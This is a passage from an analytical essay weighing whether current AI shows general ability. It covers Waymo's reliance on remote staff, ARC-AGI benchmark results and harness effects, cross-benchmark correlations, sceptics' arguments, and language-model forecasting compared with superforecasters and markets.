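Waymo's service is not strictly AI alone, because a person sometimes affects what the car does, so its crash rates describe the cars and the remote staff together. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that regulators should ask whether this combination is acceptably safe. To find out whether it achieves synergy, Waymo would have to run the cars without remote staff and compare the results. The cars might not crash more often, because they could stop whenever the software was uncertain, but they would probably block more roads.

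### Whether the sceptics were right

The sceptics were right that the executives' forecasts were far too optimistic, and that unusual situations would remain difficult after cars could handle ordinary traffic. But this does not show that driving requires a general mind, because developers also had to pay for expensive sensors, obtain permits and keep their investors after accidents. One of the services Brooks expected no earlier than 2032 arrived, in a slightly weaker form, by the start of 2025.

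A self-driving car can be worse than people in strange situations and still be much safer overall, because it does not drink, get tired or look at a phone. Waymo's record therefore does not show that driving never needed general ability. Suppose that of the 3.77 injury crashes human drivers have per million miles, 3.5 come from ordinary lapses and 0.27 from strange situations. A car that avoided 90% of the first kind but had twice as many of the second would have 0.89 crashes per million miles, 76% fewer than human drivers.

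But people still provide much of the common sense that Waymo's service needs. Remote staff interpret confusing scenes, and gig workers, paid around $20 a job, close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Its managers decide where the cars can go, and took them off freeways when the software could not handle conditions there. General ability may therefore be unnecessary for most driving in a prepared area but still useful for running a taxi service there.

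Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis become profitable. That rate would also help settle this dispute. If cars needed less help per mile while expanding to snowy cities and returning to freeways, it would be harder to argue that driving depends on human-like common sense. It would still be unclear whether a narrow system was enough, because the improvement might come from general-purpose models.

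## Language models and the tests of general ability

IBM built Deep Blue only for chess, and most of Waymo's software only drives. A single large language model, by contrast, can translate, write programs, solve mathematics problems and play games that are new to it. Such models are therefore the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that current methods produce only solutions to single tasks.

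### From predicting text to doing many tasks

The first stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, has one objective. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

−log p(next token | text so far)

over trillions of tokens. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave that token only 1%, the penalty is 4.6.

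Predicting the next word is a simple objective, but the training text covers almost everything people write about. Learning some French helps a model predict the next word in a French lesson, and learning to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. A network that keeps reducing its prediction error therefore picks up many skills that nobody programmed separately.

A pretrained model only continues text, so companies train it further. They show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the steps that earned a reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems. Models trained this way, often called reasoning models, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation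 (2026) describes pretraining on ever more text as the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024, and credits OpenAI's models o1 and o3 with first showing what the added reasoning could do.

Language models mostly did not come from adding up narrow successes. They contain none of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and nobody made them by joining single-task programs together. DeepMind came closer to that in 2022 with Gato, one network trained on many separate tasks, but Gary Marcus noted in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that it rarely did them as well as other systems of the time. Narrow projects did contribute methods, however. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning and a many-layered network, and language models now use both.

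It is harder to say whether this training produces general ability or just a very large number of specific skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems with puzzles, leans toward the second view. In its paper, the foundation says reasoning models can automate a kind of work if they already know enough about it and something can check their answers exactly. It infers that their reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. This overstates the contrast, since a doctor also reasons better about illness than about engines. Still, people can usually make some progress on a problem unlike any they have seen, and researchers can test whether a model can too.

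### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, proposed a way to do this in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a given level of skill,

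intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is greater when the test situations are less like anything the system has met. If two people learn an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needs 5 practice games and the other 500, the first has learned more efficiently, provided they started with similar knowledge. By this measure, AlphaZero's chess is less impressive than its results suggest, because it played millions of games to get there.

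Chollet also made a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that people learn early, such as that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. Here is a puzzle of the same type, in which B, R, G and Y are colours and dots are empty cells:

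"On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of whether a system can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each example pairs an input grid of colored cells with an output grid. In one simple ARC-style example, the input has a red cell in the top left corner and a ring of blue cells around an empty cell. In the output, the red cell has moved into the empty cell inside the ring. The test taker has to work out the rule from examples like this and apply it to a new grid.

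Example 2
. . . . . . . .         . . . . . . . .
B B B B . B . B         B B B B . B . B
B . . B . B . B    →    B G G B . B . B
B B B B . B B B         B B B B . B B B
. . . G . . . .         . . . . . . . .

Test
. B B B . . . . .
. B . B . B B B .
B B . B . B . . .    →    ?
B . . B . B B B .
B B B B . . . . Y
```

1. In the first example, the red cell seems to move two steps down and two to the right.
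2. The second example rules this out, because one green cell becomes two. A better guess is that the loose cell's colour fills the hole in a blue shape.
3. The second example also has a blue shape that is open at the top, and it stays empty. So the colour fills only a space that blue cells completely enclose.
4. In the test, the shape on the left encloses four cells in a bent line, while the one on the right has a gap. The answer has four yellow cells inside the left shape, and the loose yellow cell disappears.

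No example contains a bent hole or a yellow cell, so copying a previous answer would not work. The solver needs the idea of an enclosed space. KataGo lacked a similar idea when it misjudged rings of stones.

### How quickly the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 was hard for AI for about five years. In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition on it, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handmade operations. In the 2024 competition, scores reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains further on the examples in each new puzzle.

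A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that language models still scored below 20% on it, although they scored over 90% on many parts of MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects. It concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate challenges. But on 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on 17 November.

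People do not always solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles either. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. The claim that people can solve all the puzzles means that at least some people solved each one.

A more serious doubt is how much the models had trained on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The test's new puzzles would then be less unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours, in which green is 3 and magenta is 6, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark.

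This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that it had memorised the answers, since the test puzzles were private. Chollet's measure divides skill by experience, and practice on similar puzzles counts as experience, so a high score still shows real skill but less efficient learning.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was designed partly to make such practice less useful. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The 55 games used to test commercial models are secret, and the designers made them deliberately unlike the public ones.

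The scoring puts Chollet's idea of efficiency into practice. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for that level. Later levels carry more weight, and testing stops once the AI has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finished every level but was always five times slower than people would score only 4%, so a score below 1% does not mean that a model solved under 1% of the levels.

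Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could include a game if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that the average person could finish them all.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

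### Why Astra has two scores

The difference between Astra's scores comes from the harness, the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress older material when a game gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

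| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published two scores together for the same Astra model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, so the gap between them does not show improvement over time. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for Astra, a very large gain for two months. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% is misleading because the harnesses differ. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison.

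OpenAI had already complained in July about the official set-up, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI showed Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

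The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future general system should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter is fairer in one respect for comparing a model with a person, because the people in the human tests remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Memory may also explain the odd result in the table, where Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A model that does not reason privately might put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

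The extra features were not specific to these games. In earlier tests, researchers wrote a harness after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the ability in that case came from the researchers, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no hints about the rules.

### Why ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI

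OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it released the benchmark, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation, whereas much of what people do has none of these features.

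ARC Prize had expected that AI would keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, and the result refuted this. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, so people who failed to finish did not raise it.

But counting actions ignores the reasoning between moves and everything the model learned in training, both of which Chollet's definition includes. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed. More importantly, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look efficient in a new one.

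Results on Witness, a smaller private benchmark, suggest that practice may explain some of the improvement. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this fits training on similar games, though he cannot tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two puzzles are too few to settle this, and the results are for Opus 5, not Astra.

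By November, the scores no longer distinguished the leading models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so these figures are not comparable with Astra's 62.7%. The same list shows Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at static puzzles and still lack something it needs to learn an interactive game.

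### Whether abilities rise together

If one general ability lay behind a model's scores, models that did well on one test should do well on others. The research group Epoch AI uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It models a score as roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

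Under the formula, a model can score high on one test and low on another even if both measure the same ability. If a = 1, a model whose capability is 2.2 points above an exam's difficulty and 1.4 points below a puzzle set's difficulty will score 90% on the exam and 20% on the puzzles. If its capability rises by 3.6 points, it will score 90% on the puzzles too. This is close to what happened with MMLU and ARC-AGI-2, so the earlier gap between their scores was weak evidence that knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities.

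For the 37 entries on ARC Prize's list from June to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.94, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But both tests have the same format, so comparing puzzle scores with robot control is a broader check. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports scores for nine models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Seven of them can be matched to ARC-AGI-2 results, and the rank correlation is about 0.6, which is only suggestive with so few models.

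Progress within one company's models also tends to be broad. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a difficult programming benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, higher than most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the model also improved on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If true, this is better evidence of general ability than a high score on a familiar test, but the claim comes from the company selling the model.

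Correlations like these do not prove that a single ability is responsible. Children's vocabulary and shoe size rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, a company with more money and computing power can train its models separately for programming, puzzles and robotics, and improve them at all three. The better test is whether training on one kind of task improves performance on a very different one.

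### Where the profile is uneven

In the same figures, two models can be close on one task and far apart on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on the programming benchmark, only 4.4 points behind Fable 5.2, but 29.8% on the robot test, less than half of Fable 5.2's score. Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on a benchmark of business workflows but scored below Astra on one of scientific work.

In the humanoid robot test, all nine models got full marks for steering the robot around a warehouse, and the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack. The models repeatedly had trouble grasping objects.

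Some of this may be due to the controls. In a separate Robocurve experiment with real robotic arms, changing the control software but not the model raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10. As with the ARC games, a model can do poorly because of how it is connected to its task.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the full range of a model's abilities. They scored models on ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have improved in several of these areas, so the totals are out of date, but the breakdown is still useful. Because the weights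 are equal, a system could score 90% with no ability to store new long-term memories, and it might then do badly at any job that takes months to learn.

Learning after training remains a clear weakness. A model can learn the rules of a game while it plays, and it can save notes for later, as the models did during five practice runs for each robot task. But using a model does not normally change its network. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that a network tends to lose some of what it had learned when developers keep training it on new material.

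Models also need far more words than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because children also see, hear and touch things, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution. Those advantages would count as experience and prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. They probably don't account for the whole difference, but nobody has a good way to convert them into an equivalent number of words.

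Reliability is harder to judge from benchmark averages. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, and completes half of all ten-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task that takes t hours is then

0.5^(t/10).

It would have an 80% chance of completing a roughly three-hour task, but a 99% chance only if the task took less than nine minutes. Real failure rates are not this regular, but a model that can often do a day's work may still be unsuitable for work that nobody checks. In a 2025 simulation of a long-running business, every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and never recovered. Newer models are better at long tasks, so we can't infer from that result how often they fail now.

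Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase suits a system with broad abilities and unexpected gaps. A human partner could help where the system has gaps, but only if those gaps affect the task and the person does not share them.

### What LeCun and Marcus argue

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He believes a machine needs to learn how the world works, largely from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He left Meta to start a company that works on such systems.

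One of his best-known arguments, from 2023, is that a model's errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of completing 5,000 steps without an error is less than 1%. The calculation is right, but it assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and Astra kept accurate track of one ARC game for more than 700 frames. The argument therefore does not establish a general limit, although uncorrected errors still matter in long tasks.

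LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger, and the laundry results support it. The best counterargument is that Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model, more than doubled its predecessor's score on the two-armed robot test. If such gains continue and carry over to real robots, LeCun's approach may be one of several routes. Even if he is right about language models, that would not suggest that machines will always lag behind people, since he is trying to build a machine that catches up.

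In 2022 Marcus complained that AI was unreliable and coped badly with unusual circumstances. He has repeated both criticisms since, and he argues for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. One reply is that language models now do some of this themselves. In the ARC games, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it run code through a harness, it wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of guards. Marcus can fairly count this as support for using symbols, and he said much the same in 2025 about earlier models that ran code. But it weakens the idea that researchers would have to build the symbolic part by hand.

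Several of the sceptics' specific claims are out of date, while others still hold at least in part:

| Claim | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models struggle with basic arithmetic (Marcus, 2022) | Overtaken: leading models solve advanced mathematics problems |
| Image generators cannot draw a horse riding an astronaut (Marcus, 2022) | Overtaken |
| Companies show off driverless cars but never deliver them (Marcus, 2022) | Overtaken within Waymo's service areas |
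| Knowledgeable models fail at unfamiliar puzzles (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026) | Overtaken for ARC-AGI-2, though practice on similar puzzles may have helped |
| AI needs more actions than people to learn a new game (ARC Prize, before release) | Overtaken on ARC-AGI-3, when the model keeps its reasoning |
| Models cope badly with the physical world (LeCun) | Stands in part: they navigate well and grasp badly |
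| Models are unreliable in unusual situations (Marcus, 2022) | Stands in part: failures are rarer but still hard to predict |
| Models need far more data than people and learn little after training (Margondai and colleagues, 2026) | Stands, though saved notes make up for some of it |

The last claim is probably the most important for general ability, and ARC-AGI-3 barely tests it, because people can finish most of its games in a few minutes. A better test would give a model a job its training did not cover and let it work for several months with the instruction and feedback a new employee gets. If its error rate fell as quickly as the employee's, without its developers retraining it, the sceptics would lose one of their best remaining arguments.

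## Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a useful test of both claims because language models and people can answer the same questions about world events before anyone knows the answers. A forecaster may have to estimate whether a country will leave the eurozone, or what oil will cost in September. Broad knowledge should matter more here than in chess or Go, because nobody can work through the possibilities as a chess program does, and many of the questions are about one-off events.

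### Scoring a forecast

If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that does not show that the forecast was bad. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

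Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. If the bank cuts rates, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way. If the true chance is 80%, the first forecaster's average score would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain of a cut would give an average of 0.20, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

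Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability cannot expect a score better than 0.16 on this question. Scores therefore depend on how predictable the questions are, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions or the comparison adjusts for difficulty.

### What Tetlock and Ferrucci expected

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for about twenty years and found that on many political and economic questions the average expert did little better than guessing. His next project competed in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The tournament posed nearly 500 questions between 2011 and 2015, and Tetlock's project gathered over a million forecasts. About 2% of his volunteers did much better than the rest, and he called them superforecasters. One of the best, a former IBM programmer, had a Brier score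 of 0.14 in his second year, according to extracts from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. That is 0.07 on the scale above, because the book also counts the squared error on "no", which doubles every score.

In 2015, Tetlock and Gardner considered whether computers would replace human forecasters. They accepted that a well-tested statistical formula usually matches or beats expert judgement, but such formulas rarely exist for questions about world politics. Tetlock discussed two questions with David Ferrucci, the chief engineer of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. A computer could look up which two Russian leaders had traded jobs. To estimate whether two leaders would trade jobs again, it would need to make an informed guess about Vladimir Putin's intentions and how Russian politics works.

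Ferrucci thought machines might get better at "mimicking human meaning", and so at predicting what people do. But he said "there's a difference between mimicking and reflecting meaning and originating meaning". Tetlock and Gardner concluded that human judgement would always have a place in originating meaning. They expected more partnerships between people and computers, like those in freestyle chess, which could sometimes beat both people and machines. Ferrucci wanted to pair experts with computers to overcome the experts' biases. Such a team could do better than the experts alone without doing better than the computer alone.

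The point about meaning is weak support for teams. A Brier score measures only how accurate the probabilities are, so a machine that merely mimics meaning could still forecast better than a person who originates it. Tetlock and Gardner also thought machines were a long way from forecasting like superforecasters. Gardner has since written in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that AI was slightly worse than ordinary people and far behind superforecasters in July 2023, but "that hasn't lasted".

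### How a language model makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program, often called a scaffold, that organises their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a 7% chance. Its stated reason was that several difficult things would all have to happen, including finding a treatment that worked against many viruses and persuading people to use it for a mild illness.

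The system built by the company Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, and discards material that is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

Drawing several estimates reduces the effect of a single strange answer. If five attempts give 52%, 57%, 60%, 64% and 85%, their median is 60%. Many developers then correct for a model's habit of being too cautious or too confident, often with a method called Platt scaling:

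log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the original probability and q the corrected one. The developer chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. If the model has been too cautious, b will be above 1. With a = 0 and b = 2, for example, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by a company that runs forecasting tournaments, this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016.

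The choice of model mattered most in Metaculus' early bot tournaments, but scaffolds later made a clear difference. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. By comparison, better models were adding about 0.9 points a month. Evidence for particular techniques is weaker. Among that season's prize-winners, bots that avoided extreme probabilities tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026), a survey from the next spring, found almost no correlation (−0.03) among 41 bots.

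Usually only the scaffold is specific to forecasting, so these systems are less narrow than Deep Blue or KataGo.

### Early hybrids and tests on past events

In IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran from 2017 to 2019, teams built systems that combined people with statistical models. One system, SAGE, showed augmentation by forecasting more accurately than people who had no machine forecasts. The statistical models could not produce forecasts for every question on their own because they needed suitable past data.

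Language models made AI alone more competitive with human forecasters. In 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, described a system that searched for news and came close to the accuracy of a competitive human crowd's combined forecast. The same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested 991 people and found that those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24–28% more accurate than other participants, as Metaculus reports. The study did not compare them with the AI alone, so it could not show whether they improved on it.

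Researchers often tested early AI forecasters on events that had already happened. These tests are quick, but the model may find an article written after the event or may have learned the outcome in training. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Before Platt scaling, an adjustment the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi also informally reported that the result did not hold on other questions. Metaculus therefore gives more weight to tests on future events.

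### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half concern data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. As Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot be in the models' training data because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

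In October 2025, the best language model listed, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's trend line suggested that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The evidence of a difference was somewhat stronger, but still weak, for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

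The human data in this comparison are limited. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, when 39 of them answered once. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute also warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

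### AI that has seen the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench also received the market price for each market question. A system could therefore score well by staying close to a probability that other people had worked out. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasts with the prices using the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
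|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeated the price they saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows directly compare market plus AI with AI alone. The models answered the same questions with and without the market price, and seeing the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs. The combination did much better than AI alone, but it was not synergy because the models would have scored better still by repeating the market price.

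Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used prices ten days newer than those the forecasters had seen. No entry clearly beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market before that correction.

Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters is weak evidence that AI alone is better. Outside teams do not publish what their systems used, so Cassi's system may have relied on the market price. If it did, its score partly reflects the knowledge of the people betting in the market. The superforecasters also had the price, and some used it as a starting point.

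Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that raises the same problem. An AI system did about as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions, but its explanations listed market trackers among its main sources. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before a cut in September 2025, they gave it a 100% chance, while the AI at one point gave it less than 90%. After the cut, a forecast of 100% scored 0 and one of 90% scored 0.01 (lower is better), so one decision is very weak evidence of who forecasts better.

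### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run fresher comparisons between its Pros, a group of its top forecasters, and a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A negative average means that the Pros did better:

| Quarter | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
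| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The Pros' lead seemed to grow even as language models improved, but the intervals are wide enough that the growth could be due to chance.

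In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus compared their forecasts with those of the ten leading bots. The Pros still won, but their lead had nearly disappeared since the previous comparison.

### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Metaculus' own simple bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. In spring 2026 the best of them was 33rd of 1,130, but a more elaborate system from the company Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

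An AI won for the first time that summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The result shows that AI can compete with good forecasters, but not that it beats the best ones, who may not have entered. Luck also affects who comes first among so many entrants. The scoring favours entrants whose forecasts are accurate for longest, which suits a bot that can follow every question without getting tired.

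Human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the people the bots beat in the Cup may have been working in human-AI teams. That would count against the claim that such teams reliably beat AI alone, but the published rankings do not separate people who used AI from those who did not.

Profits from betting are harder to interpret. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to help turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. People who lost money with similar tools are much less likely to make the news, and this example also involved a person working with AI.

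### Forecasts that combine people and AI

Two older results suggest that adding human forecasts can make AI forecasts more accurate. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast. Both models became more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Those models were much weaker than today's AI forecasters, so human forecasts had more to add.

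In its developers' tests, a later system, the AIA Forecaster, did worse than the consensus of active prediction markets, but combining the two did better than either alone. Because a market pools what many people know, one person working with the AI might add much less.

Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It keeps people involved in all its client work and says it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters there, but it admits that the sample is small. Testing the claim would require comparing the combined forecasts of superforecasters and AI with those of AI alone on the same new questions.

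### When averaging helps

A person can improve an AI's forecasts even if the person is less accurate, because some of their errors may cancel out. Assume that neither is biased, so that neither is too high or too low on average. Let the spread (standard deviation) of their errors be σ_A for the AI and σ_H for the person, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. The expected squared error of an equal average is

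(σ_A² + σ_H² + 2ρσ_Aσ_H) / 4.

The average beats the AI if this is less than σ_A², which means

ρ < (3σ_A² − σ_H²) / (2σ_Aσ_H).

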